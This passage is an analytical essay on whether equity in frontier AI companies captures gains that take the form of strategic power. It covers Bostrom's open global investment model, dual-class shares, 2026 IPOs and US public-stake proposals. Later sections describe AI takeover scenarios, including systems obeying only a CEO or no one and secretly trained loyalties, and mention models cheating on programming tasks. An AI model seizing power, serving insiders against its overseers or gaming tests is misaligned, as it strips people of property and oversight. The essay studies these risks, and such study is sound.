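# Would owning shares in a frontier AI company capture gains that arrive as strategic power?

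## What a share entitles its owner to, and what strategic power is

Equity is ownership of part of a company, and a share is one unit of it. A small number of companies, most of them American, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and investors in many countries, including government-owned funds, have bought shares in them. For most buyers this is an ordinary investment, but for a government it can also be a kind of insurance. If AI turns out to be transformative, meaning able to change the economy and national security about as deeply as the industrial revolution did, a country with no leading developer of its own might still receive some of the gains by owning part of a foreign one.

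*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, in this way. Companies would develop AGI, and private investors, funds and governments anywhere could buy their shares. Even strategic rivals of the United States could invest, perhaps with a 20% cap for any one country.

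Whether owning shares in a frontier AI company would capture the gains from transformative AI depends on the form those gains take. A company can pay its shareholders only from money it has earned, and much of what transformative AI offers may be military superiority or political leverage, which no company sells at a profit. Shares might still capture most of the gains, or only the part that companies sell, or very little unless the owner also has access to the technology and physical control over some of it.

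An AI company's host state is the state whose law and force it is subject to, at present usually the United States. An outside holder is a shareholder, such as a Japanese pension fund or the government of Canada, that neither runs the company nor governs the territory it operates in. The question matters most to middle powers, which are states such as the UK, Japan, Korea and Canada that have real economic or diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer.

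### The claim, the vote and the price

Once a company has paid its suppliers, workers, lenders and taxes, what is left belongs to the shareholders in proportion to their holdings. That may be nothing in a bad year, and it has no upper limit unless the company's charter sets one. The directors can pay the profit out as a dividend or keep it in the business, and an ordinary shareholder cannot force them to pay. A shareholder's percentage can also fall when the company issues new shares, which is known as dilution. If a company increases its number of shares by a quarter and sells the new ones to others, a fund that held 2% of the company then holds 1.6%.

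Most shares also carry a vote on board members and some large decisions, but a company can separate the vote from the claim on profit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does this, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public. Its Class A shares have one vote each. Its Class N shares have the same claim on profit and, with minor exceptions, no vote. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company that the founders set up, has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profit.

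A share gives its owner no right to use what the company makes. A shareholder in a carmaker still has to pay for a car, and a shareholder in an AI company has no more access to its models than any other customer.

The price of a share reflects the payments that buyers expect from it. Suppose that they expect a share to pay $4 at the end of every year, indefinitely, and that they want a return of 8% a year for an investment of that risk. The payment due in one year is worth 4/1.08 = $3.70 to them now, the payment due in two years 4/1.08² = $3.43, and so on. The whole series adds up to

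price = yearly dividend / required return = 4 / 0.08 = $50.

Suppose the company builds a system that finds weaknesses in computer networks. If it sells the system to banks and the profit raises the expected annual dividend from $4 to $5, the share price rises to $5/0.08 = $62.50. If it gives the system to the host state's army for nothing, the expected dividend stays at $4 and the price at $50, however much the army gains. If the gift also takes engineers away from products and the dividend falls to $3.80, the price drops to $47.50, so the shareholder loses money even though the country is safer. The government might later repay the company with contracts or lighter rules, but the share price would then rise only because the expected dividend had risen.

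Many fast-growing companies pay no dividend for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts one part of his commentary on the filing under the heading "There Will Be No Dividends". This does not break the link between price and payments. A buyer who plans to sell after a year will pay

price now = (dividend in a year + price in a year) / 1.08,

and the price in a year depends in the same way on the year after it. Somewhere down the line, somebody has to expect cash from the company, through dividends, a buyback of shares or a takeover.

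Share prices can respond to news about revenue. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Shares Slide 3%* reports that Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 3.1% on 4 December 2026 after a report that OpenAI had about $50 billion of annualised revenue against an internal target of more than $60 billion. The Nasdaq fell about 2% the same day, so the news about OpenAI probably explains only part of the drop.

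Because a share's price reflects expected growth, a late buyer also pays for much of the future gain in advance. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, by Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, puts Anthropic's value at its November 2026 listing at roughly $1.5 trillion. At a required return of 8%, justifying that value takes payments of about $120 billion a year forever. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's revenue, before any costs, was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Buyers at the listing price are therefore already paying for enormous expected growth. They earn the ordinary 8% if that growth arrives as expected, and more only if it exceeds expectations.

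### Strategic power and gains that nobody pays for

Strategic power is the ability of a state or group to coerce, deter or govern others by military, cyber, economic or political means. Bostrom writes that AGI could add to it even if nobody designed the system for war, through planning and logistics, the operation of drones and robots, faster military research, and cyber and information operations. He adds that if AI makes one economy grow much faster than the others, the resulting gap in wealth will probably lead to a gap in military power.

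A non-marketed gain is a benefit that nobody pays the company for. Much strategic power would probably be of this kind.

A developer might give its host state's army sole use of a model that can break into other countries' power grids. If the army pays, the payment covers the developer's costs and some margin. The advantage over every other army is worth far more to the state than that payment, and the developer receives none of the difference. The developer also gives up whatever foreign buyers would have paid.

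Deterrence does not even involve a transaction. A state deters an attack when others hold back because they expect to lose more from its response than they could gain by attacking. The benefit is avoiding war, and it goes to everyone under the state's protection, whether or not they own shares. Foreign shareholders do not receive it, and may be among the people deterred.

A state can influence other states' politics when they depend on it. Suppose a dozen governments run their tax offices and intelligence analysis on models from one foreign company. The company collects subscription fees, but its home state's diplomats can obtain concessions such as a vote in an international body or a military base, because the governments know that the home state could cut off the service.

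Strategic power and non-marketed gains only partly overlap. States pay for some strategic power. Bostrom points to Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other listed American companies, which make most of the country's advanced weapons. Many non-marketed gains have nothing to do with power, such as the $80 a month gained by a user who would have paid $100 for a service that costs $20. The shareholder captures neither that $80 nor the state's extra security. But the user's gain harms nobody, while a state's gain in power usually weakens the position of some other state, possibly the one that owns the shares.

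### From the total gain to the holder's account

For a gain from AI to reach an outside holder through its shares, the company has to sell something at a profit, the charter has to allot part of the profit to the holder, and the host state has to let the holder collect it. After that, the holder must be able to buy what it wanted with the money. Everything up to the collecting can be written as a product:

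R = G × s × h × c

- G is the total gain from the company's AI in a year, including the part that nobody pays for.
- s is the share of G that the company turns into profit.
- h is the holder's share of that profit, after any cap on what investors may receive and after dilution.
- c is the fraction that the holder actually collects, after taxes, restrictions and any expropriation (a state's taking of property, openly or by rules that strip it of its value).
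- R is what the holder receives.

This formula is crude, and putting a dollar figure on something like deterrence is cruder still. The formula is useful mainly for showing how the steps depend on one another. If G is $1,000 billion, s is 20%, h is 1% and c is 70%, the holder receives $1.4 billion a year. If most of the gain instead takes the form of power, and the company turns only 0.2% of it into profit, the holder receives $14 million a year. To get back to $1.4 billion, the holder would have to own the whole company instead of 1% of it.

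Since s, h and c are all fractions, R can never be larger than G multiplied by the smallest of them. If any one of them is near zero, R is a tiny fraction of G, however large the other two are. For example, a holder with excellent legal protection and a large stake still gets almost nothing if the company makes almost no sales.

"Near zero" here means small compared with the total. Bostrom notes that if wealth becomes astronomical, even a very diluted holding might be enough for any need that does not depend on having more than others, as when one person owns ten solar systems and another owns a thousand galaxies. He does not rely on this point, partly because many people and states care how they rank.

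Multiplying four best guesses can also mislead, because the terms may move together. Bostrom thinks that AI companies would be more exposed to nationalisation if they made prodigious profits or became central to national security. For example, there might be two equally likely futures, one in which the total gain is $100 billion and holders collect everything they are due, and another in which the gain is $10,000 billion and they collect 1%. Leaving s and h aside, the amount collected is $100 billion in both futures. But multiplying the average gain of $5,050 billion by the average fraction collected, 50.5%, gives $2,550 billion, which is about twenty-five times too high. If the largest gains are also those that a host state is least willing to share, an investor who estimates each term on its own will be far too hopeful.

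The last step, turning money into what the holder wanted, cannot be a factor in the product because it is not a fraction of a sum. A fund that has collected $1.4 billion can build hospitals or buy fighter aircraft, but it cannot buy a capability that the host state keeps off the market. Bostrom accepts that a host government may restrict sales of advanced AI, and that shareholding would not then guarantee other states their geostrategic position, though it would still give them a better chance at the economic gains.

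A stake can also bring a return in kind. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, an Argentine press report, the deal made it the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses and made its Azure service the only cloud on which OpenAI could run. In the quarter to 30 September 2026, Microsoft took in $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, almost 11% of its total revenue. Microsoft still has to pay for the computing out of that money, and none of it is a dividend. It came from contracts that Microsoft negotiated alongside its investment, which someone who bought the same shares from another investor would not get. For a government, the equivalent might be a data centre on its own soil or a guaranteed right to run the models. The value of such terms is additional to R, and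 can be substantial even when R is tiny.

### Who owns the leading companies now

Claims on profit are spread fairly widely, but control is concentrated. At Anthropic, the founders' Class F share outvotes all other shareholders together on general matters, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. SpaceX, whose AI arm develops the Grok models, went public in June 2026. According to its amended registration statement (*S-1/A*), Elon Musk can decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. As Bostrom observed in 2025, Alphabet and Meta have been publicly traded for years, but a few shareholders hold the controlling stakes.

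OpenAI has no listed shares and, as Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported, no plan to go public before 2027. A non-profit foundation controls it. A restructuring in October 2025 gave the foundation a 26% stake, Ámbito reports, and removed an earlier cap on investors' profits. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation's interests were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares.

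Anthropic's ownership is the best documented because of its listing. Its largest outside owners are Amazon and Google, which also sell it computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) takes those figures from the preliminary filing. Both stakes are in Class N shares, which generally have no vote. Each of the seven founders held 3.6% to 3.7% of the Class A shares before the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Employees also hold shares and options, and a subsidiary with a public-benefit purpose has just under 5%, according to Mint.

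Public investors were the last to buy shares. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each for about $93.5 billion. That is roughly 6% of the company at a value of $1.5 trillion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

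Governments also own shares through their funds, but the size of their stakes is harder to establish. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for unlisted shares, lists the Qatar Investment Authority, Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's Temasek as investors but gives no amounts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that another Singaporean fund, GIC, has invested more than $4.5 billion. It also reports that the company has disclosed only Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, as significant shareholders, since it does not name investors with less than 5%. That suggests that no sovereign fund has reached 5%. GIC's $4.5 billion, valued at what it paid, would be 0.3% of the company at its listing value. Its actual share is presumably higher, because GIC bought when the company was worth less, but on any plausible estimate h for a sovereign fund is a few per cent at most.

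## The case that shares would carry the gains

Those who expect shares to carry the gains from AI can accept that foreign governments own very little of the leading companies today and see this as a reason to widen ownership. Bostrom's proposal for an "open global investment" model is the most developed argument of this kind. He offers it as an option to compare with others and says he holds it without much conviction. He also thinks the world is already fairly close to it, so the main thing to avoid is a move away from it, such as nationalisation.

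### How open global investment would work

Bostrom considers both one AGI company and several, without choosing between them. His worked example has a single publicly traded American corporation, AGI Corp. Governments would help it get far ahead, for instance by subsidizing it or limiting its competitors' access to advanced chips, and it could buy those competitors. With several companies, governments would not give this help, and the result would look much like the present.

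AGI Corp's shares might come in three classes. All three would carry a claim on profit, but a Class A share would have one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, with some of Class C going to the founders. Bostrom adds that the United States could use the right to buy Class C shares in negotiations, for example to persuade other countries to join its restrictions on chip exports.

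He gives these numbers only as an illustration, and he would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. But under them, a shareholder's portion of the votes can be very different from their portion of the profit. Suppose AGI Corp has issued 900 Class A shares, 90 Class B and 10 Class C, all earning the same profit per share. The Class A shares then carry 900 votes, the Class B shares 900 and the Class C shares 10,000, for a total of 11,800. The Class C holders own 1% of the company but have 85% of the votes. A foreign government that had bought 200 Class A shares would receive 20% of the profit and have 1.7% of the votes.

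That 20% is also the ceiling that Bostrom suggests for any one country. It would rarely limit middle powers, because few of them could afford a stake near that size. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value a 5% stake in six leading American technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) at about $800 billion, which makes the six together worth about $16 trillion. They put Norway's state fund, the largest in the world, at $2.2 trillion. If the fund sold everything else it owned and bought shares in these six at current prices, it would have less than 14% of them.

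Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gives some idea of what open investment looks like. British savers could apply for shares at the offer price through a dedicated retail scheme, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), and anyone whose broker deals in American shares could buy them afterwards. The claim on profit was therefore about as open as Bostrom would wish, at least to people with savings in friendly countries, but control was not open to them because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

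The rest of the model is meant to stop the host state from taking the company or its profits. American leaders would promise, at the start and periodically afterwards, not to nationalise AGI Corp, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Ideally they would write these promises into laws and treaties, though Bostrom thinks even informal pledges are better than nothing. The company could place some of its intellectual property in overseas holding companies, as oil and mining firms do when they operate under unstable governments. It could also keep data centres and copies of its models abroad, so that a seizure at home would not capture everything. Foreign governments might also share the keys to a shutdown mechanism.

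### Three reasons to rely on ownership

Bostrom's first reason is that property law is well tested. Courts have dealt with disputes between companies and their shareholders for centuries, whereas nobody knows how a new institution designed for AGI would behave under pressure. He also argues that American law protects an owner better than it protects a treaty partner.

Bostrom's second reason is that wide ownership gives powerful people a motive to defend the company. Senators, pension funds and rich families who owned shares in AGI Corp would lose money if the government confiscated it, and would also fear for their other property. Companies that build expensive infrastructure in risky countries sometimes take on prominent local families as co-investors for the same reason. American defence contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts.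 Bostrom doubts that AI companies can do the same, because they will employ few people for their size and may be blamed for destroying jobs, so he wants them to have shareholders in many places instead.

This protects American owners better than foreign ones. If Washington forced only foreigners to sell, American shareholders would lose nothing directly and could perhaps buy the shares cheaply. Bostrom would presumably answer that forcing foreigners to sell weakens property rights for everyone, and that investors know it. That answer might hold in ordinary times, but in a military crisis many American investors would probably see a difference between themselves and a rival state's fund.

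The third reason is that the model could be put in place soon. It needs no new international body or large public budget, and the people who run and fund AI companies would mostly prefer it to nationalisation. Events since 2025 support Bostrom here. When he wrote, the public could buy into Anthropic or xAI, the developer of Grok, only indirectly, and both are now part of listed companies. However, a company can list its shares without the host state promising foreign shareholders anything, and those promises are the difficult part of the model.

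Bostrom's fourth argument matters more than the other three for gains that nobody pays for. He expects AGI Corp to respond more than a normal company would to its shareholders' non-financial interests, since its products might change the world they live in. A Japanese pension fund, for example, has a financial interest in AGI Corp selling a powerful cyberweapon to the American army, but its members also have to live next to the countries that would respond to it. If enough shareholders objected, the company might decline the sale. A share could therefore give its owner some influence over strategic power even if it paid no dividend from that power.

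I think this is the most promising part of the case, but it depends on shareholders having votes. In the illustration above, a fifth of the company came with 1.7% of the votes. Bostrom himself notes that competition also weakens it, since if one company turns down a profitable product because it is harmful, another may supply it.

When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the people who run a company often benefit from it more than its other owners do. The builders of a superintelligence could shape it to favour themselves over their fellow shareholders. Bostrom replied that officials, university heads and charity executives also misuse their positions, so the objection counts against companies only if the problem is worse there. This is a fair answer for someone choosing between forms of governance, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to buy the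 shares.

### The inequality comparison

Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a project belonging to the United States, and he supports this with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. To calculate it, line up the whole population from poorest to richest and plot the share of the total that belongs to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. If B is the area under that curve, then

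Gini = 1 − 2B.

Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned an AGI project in equal shares and nobody else owned any of it, the Lorenz curve of ownership would stay at zero for the other 95.8% of humanity and then rise in a straight line to 100%. The area under the curve would be a triangle of size ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, so the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958, or about 0.96.

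To estimate how unequal ownership would be under open investment, Bostrom starts from the distribution of the world's wealth, which has a Gini coefficient of about 0.89. He guesses that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is slightly higher, at 0.90 to 0.92, because financial assets are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of all wealth. By this measure, even the stock market spreads ownership more widely than a project that belongs equally to every American.

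The arithmetic is right, but it compares an assumed distribution for one model with a guess for the other, based on how shares in general are distributed. Founders, staff and early investors own a large part of the AI companies, so ownership of these firms is probably more concentrated than 0.90 to 0.92. But Bostrom regards equal ownership by all Americans as optimistic, since officials might run a national project with little democratic control. It is hard to say which error is larger, and a gap of about 0.05 leaves little room for either.

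He applies the comparison to influence as well as money, and for votes it depends heavily on the share classes. At Anthropic, seven founders have 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Suppose that the other 49.9% were spread across the world in the same way as shares in general. Since seven people are a negligible part of the population, the area under the curve is simply 0.499 times what it was before, and

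Gini for votes = 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91) = 0.955.

Bostrom's range of 0.90 to 0.92 gives a result between 0.95 and 0.96, practically the same as for the American project. An open stock market with one controlling share loses almost all of the advantage.

The Gini coefficient also ignores where people live. A project owned equally by 4.2% of humanity scores 0.958 whether the owners are all Americans or spread evenly over every country. Those two cases are completely different for the government of Korea, and taking geography into account strengthens Bostrom's case. He points out that open investment does much better if one cares about geographical spread. He adds that many governments would tax their residents' dividends and spend the money on people who own no shares, but he accepts that taxes on the company itself would go mainly to the country where it is incorporated.

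Finally, the 0.90 to 0.92 covers profits and votes but not military use. Suppose people outside the United States own 40% of AGI Corp. If the company sells everything it makes, they receive 40% of the gain. If nine-tenths of the gain is military power that stays with the American state, they receive 40% of the remaining tenth, or 4% of the whole. Under nationalisation they receive nothing in either case. Open investment still gives them more, but its advantage falls from 40 percentage points to 4. For the other 96% of the gain, everyone's position is the same under both models.

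### If the United States restricts exports

Bostrom accepts that shares would not secure other states' strategic position if the United States restricted exports. He adds that the United States might keep the best systems even from its own citizens. He thinks a rival such as China might then pursue its own project, even if it owned much of the American companies and trusted the United States to respect its property.

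He replies that open investment should be compared with two realistic alternatives, a secret American government project like the Manhattan Project and a private company closed to outsiders. Under either one, other states would face the same export restrictions, have no claim on the profits, and have more reason to race. With shares, they have a claim on the profits and some say in which products the company sells, and their political and business leaders may have their own money in it. He thinks the prospect of profit is not enough to make rivals give up their projects now, though it might be enough if racing came to look extremely dangerous.

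I find this ranking of the options convincing. If the best systems will stay in American hands whatever happens, owning part of what they earn is better than owning none of it. But he concedes that a project run jointly by several countries might give its members firmer assurances, and he prefers open investment mainly because it would be quicker, cheaper and easier to keep secure. The reply also helps a government less than it may seem to, because the host state decides between open investment and a Manhattan Project. A finance minister with $10 billion to spend has to choose between shares and something else, such as computing capacity at home, and ranking the models does not settle that choice.

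Someone who accepts Bostrom's point that a tiny stake might be enough in a very rich world can also hold this view without caring much about strategic position. The practical task is then to make sure governments own at least a small stake.

### Public funds that would buy AI shares

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that invests public money, often from oil. *Lead, Own, Share*, a paper by L. Epstein shared by Matrice Jacobine (2025), recommends such funds as a main tool for governments facing transformative AI. It considers savings funds, which build up wealth for later generations; stabilisation funds, which pay out when the economy is doing badly; and strategic funds, which buy assets the state wants for reasons other than the return. The funds might buy shares in frontier developers, as well as computing infrastructure and firms further up the supply chain, with holdings ranging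 from small minority stakes to majority control. The owning state's citizens would benefit through income and more influence over how companies develop AI.

Those two benefits require different assets. A savings fund could get its income from a small holding of non-voting shares. A strategic fund seeking influence would need enough votes to affect decisions, or physical assets in its own country. Ordinary listed shares usually carry votes, but where the founders hold a majority of the votes, as they do on general matters at Anthropic, no stake bought on the stock market can outvote them.

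Bostrom also cites several proposals for governments to borrow in order to invest in AI, including one for a British "AI bond". Borrowing makes more sense here than it would for most shares. If AI replaces many workers, a government will collect less income tax and pay more in benefits, probably in the same years that AI companies are most profitable. Suppose a government borrows $10 billion at 4% to buy AI shares, and so pays $400 million a year in interest. If AI transforms the economy and the shares rise fivefold, it has $50 billion in shares when its budget is in trouble. If AI falls short of expectations and the shares halve, it has lost $5 billion plus the interest, but its workers still have jobs and pay tax. I think this is a strong argument for using AI shares as a hedge against lost tax revenue, provided that the gains show up in company profits.

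### The American proposals of 2026

In 2026 several American politicians and executives proposed that the public should own part of the AI companies. The United States government was already a large investor. It took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, a stake later worth as much as $61 billion and then, after a sharp fall, about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank, whose analyst Tad DeHaven complains that Congress approved none of the stakes. Intel shows how well shares in strategic technology can pay an early buyer, and how quickly a third of a stake's value can disappear.

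The smallest proposal, which so far is only a suggestion, came from OpenAI. According to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company and suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into a government-run fund. The American public would then share in the growth. Hill and Menke, who support the idea but want a larger and permanent fund, calculate that 5% of the six companies would bring in about $1,400 billion if the government sold a tenth of the shares each year for ten years while the price rose by 10% a year. That is roughly $410 a year for each American, and the government would have no shares left after ten years.

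President Trump has been favourable but vague. In early June he said that a government stake could be "a partnership with the American public" (Beecher Local, *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies*, 2026), and later that month he argued that it would make Americans rich (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). The White House gave no size or purpose for the stake. Fortune (2026) cites a report that the commerce secretary wanted a sovereign wealth fund while the treasury secretary preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Trump had ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but no fund existed by June 2026. In an interview published around the start of October, he said "I might" when asked whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI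 and Anthropic*, 2026), but he rejected nationalising the leading developers (TGCOM24, *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*). Any deal would now face a hostile Congress, since the Democrats won control in the midterm elections and DeHaven expects them to investigate the existing stakes in 2027.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, went much further. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, paid in their own shares. Aruba Today reports in *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants* that it would apply to firms with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, within 90 days according to Thomson Reuters. Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create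 $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and block decisions that hurt the public. A yearly payout of 5% from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American, as Sanders promises. However, the $7 trillion figure is based on current share prices, and investors would probably pay less for companies that had just lost half their stock to a tax.

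The commission might also find blocking difficult. If the tax took half of Anthropic's Class A shares and left the founders' share alone, the commission would have about 25% of the votes on general matters, against 50.1% for the founders. The day after its introduction, the bill had no number, committee or cosponsors. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders has said he will then reintroduce a separate bill banning superintelligence.

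All three proposals would benefit Americans, and foreign shareholders would help pay for them. If the companies issued new shares to the government, a Canadian pension fund that owned 1% of a company would have 0.95% after Altman's plan and 0.5% after Sanders's. Altman's plan could still be worth it to the fund if it gave the American government a reason to protect the value of the shares.

That reason would be weak. Suppose the government owned 5% of a company and ordered it to hand over a $100 billion system without payment. The government would lose $5 billion on its shares and gain $100 billion. If it owned half the company, it would lose $50 billion and still come out $50 billion ahead. The Canadian fund would bear its part of the loss and receive none of the system.

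## The case that power would bypass the shareholders

Some sceptics make what can be called the control argument. They expect most outside shareholders to end up like the Canadian fund in that example, with their shares and legal rights intact but no part of the system. They assume that courts will still protect property and companies will still pay dividends, but that the executives or officials who direct the AI systems will gain the power.

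Other sceptics doubt that the shares would even keep their value as claims on money. Ownership is a legal record that somebody has to enforce, and advanced AI may change who is strong enough to enforce it. This is the force argument.

A government should prepare differently for confiscation and for power that bypasses shareholders, though people often confuse the two because both leave the shareholder with little say. Better legal protection for foreign investors reduces the risk of confiscation, but it does not help if the company pays every dividend on time while its chief executive, or its host state, uses the best systems to dominate everyone else.

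### Dividends without control

Managers decide what a company builds, who gets it first and what it may do, and these decisions can bring them things other than money. One LessWrong reader of Bostrom's paper gave the example of xAI, which the reader thought had tilted Grok towards the Republican Party, presumably to influence people who use the company's site. If that is right, outside investors in xAI received none of the influence, and they received no revenue from it either, because nobody bought it.

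The gap could be much wider with a more capable system. Suppose AGI Corp, the single company in Bostrom's example, can run 10 million copies of its best model. It rents out 9 million and keeps 1 million for its own research, security and dealings with governments, on instructions that only the chief executive and a few engineers see. The shareholders receive the profit on the 9 million, and the accounts record the other million as a cost. If those million copies invent a better product, the shareholders gain too. But if they work out how a rival government will negotiate, or which arguments would win over a particular senator, that knowledge stays with whoever reads the output.

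Much then depends on whom the system obeys. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, points out that a company and a government each always have an interest in telling the AI to follow them. Neither would be telling it to follow the shareholders. Alexander wonders whether anyone has asked officials to check developers' written rules for a line that favours the company in a conflict with the government. He thinks a polite letter from the White House could probably get such a line changed now, with enormous consequences later.

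In principle, shareholders could elect a board that writes the rules in their favor, but many of them have no votes. One of Bostrom's readers turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation. As the reader remembered it, the money would have gone through a special vehicle whose manager held all the votes. Anthropic later listed at about $1.5 trillion. Even if new share issues had cut the reader's percentage by two-thirds, the investment would have grown about 500-fold but still carried no vote.

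Shareholders would be easier to bypass if AI progressed very rapidly. Bostrom expects that regulators would then be too slow, and that much would depend on the judgement of the few people in key positions. He is writing about governments, but the point applies at least as strongly to ordinary shareholders, who usually vote once a year.

Control may also lie with government officials. Bostrom notes that the American government typically owns no direct stake in the companies that make its weapons, yet it controls them more closely than almost any other private firms. It is their main buyer, decides who gets security clearance, and stations its own staff in their plants. Under the Defense Production Act, it can require them to fill its orders first. A foreign fund that owns 5% of such a company gets dividends but not the use of the weapons, which the United States has without owning any shares.

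Bostrom replies, as he did about self-serving managers, that a government laboratory might also try to seize power. The reader who had raised Grok asked whether measures of corruption could settle whether companies or governments are worse. Bostrom doubted that the academic literature would help, and thought the answer might depend on how far one trusts the particular people likely to run AI companies or a government project over the next few years.

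His other answer is that open investment creates two vetoes. A project goes ahead only if both the company and the host government want it, whereas a government-run project needs only the government's approval. Outside shareholders hold neither veto. Suppose the company and the government would each approve a given abuse of power with 30% probability. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both approve is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The second veto helps when only one of them stands to gain, as with a chief executive who wants to overthrow the government. But both might gain from a deal at foreigners' expense, in which Washington gets exclusive use of a cyberweapon and the company gets lighter regulation. Their approvals would then tend to coincide, and the chance that both approve would be closer to 30%.

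The control argument is weakest where several companies compete. If customers can buy the model that insiders use, or an equally good one from a rival, insiders have an advantage only for the few weeks or months before release. So the control argument matters most if one or two developers get far ahead, or if they stop selling their best systems.

### If nobody enforces the share register

A share works because a court will order the company to honour it, and because the state could overpower a company that ignored the court. Supporters of the force argument think AI could take away the state's ability to do that. Suppose a chief executive has built a system that obeys only him, and the board lawfully dismisses him. It is hard to see what would make him leave. A system that obeyed nobody would have even less reason to honour human contracts. It could also acquire everything legally, by persuading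 people to sign their property away.

These sceptics compare shareholders to the Aztecs, who had plenty of gold but weaker weapons than the Spanish. They accept that several AI systems might respect one another's property, much as countries keep treaties because war would be worse for them, but they don't expect the arrangement to include humans. They add that even a benevolent system might have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

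One reply is that respect for property can survive without police. The biologist John Maynard Smith showed this with a simple game. Two animals meet over a territory worth V. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning V or of losing C, the cost of injury. Suppose that every animal follows the rule "fight if you were here first, otherwise withdraw". Each is first half the time, so it averages V/2. An animal that always fights gets V when it is first, because the other withdraws, and (V − C)/2 when it is second. Its average is

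½V + ½ × (V − C)/2 = (3V − C)/4,

which is less than V/2 whenever C is greater than V. As long as fights cost more than the territory is worth, respecting the first arrival pays better than always fighting. Wolf packs do in fact keep to surprisingly strict boundaries.

This reply assumes that the two sides are evenly matched. If the second animal wins with probability p, attacking is worth pV − (1 − p)C, so it pays whenever

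p > C / (V + C).

With V = 10 and C = 40, an attack is worthwhile only if p, the chance of winning, is above 80%. At even odds its expected value is −15, but at 99% it is 9.5. The sceptics think that advanced AI, or whoever controls it, would have odds close to the latter. C can include more than injury, though. A state that seizes foreigners' shares also loses future investors and trading partners, which might keep the threshold above any realistic p. This would restrain a country with transformative AI less if it no longer needed as much foreign money and trade, which may be the case.

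A more specific reply is that the way developers train AI would make a takeover hard to hide. Companies publish rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the models to follow them. No company would publish a rule telling its model to help the chief executive take over, and training a model to do so secretly would require the staff who train and test it to stay quiet for months while the government and rival companies watched. Most of the people in charge are also rich, and few of them want a revolution. If AI systems keep following roughly the present kind of rules (help users, obey national law, defer to a board that can amend the rules), today's economy would develop into the new one without a break, and money would stay valuable.

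Sceptics answer that current models sometimes cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they have not really absorbed their developers' rules. Defenders say that training happened to reward cheating on those tasks, and that models otherwise mostly follow the rules. Sceptics also doubt that rules written for chatbots would hold for a superintelligence, or that an official document offers much protection from whoever can replace it at the last moment. They add that OpenAI tells its models not to act as law enforcers, which seems to undercut the hope that AI would uphold property rights. That objection is weaker, since a system can refrain from stealing without trying to stop others from stealing.

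Even if the defenders are right, their case should reassure American shareholders more than foreign ones. A system that obeys national law would also carry out a law that forced foreigners to sell their shares, and host states have overridden owners before. Some defenders expect the government to get a place on the body that controls the rules once it understands the military stakes. Shareholders would then keep their shares while officials held the power, as the control argument predicts.

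### Why capital might matter more than ever

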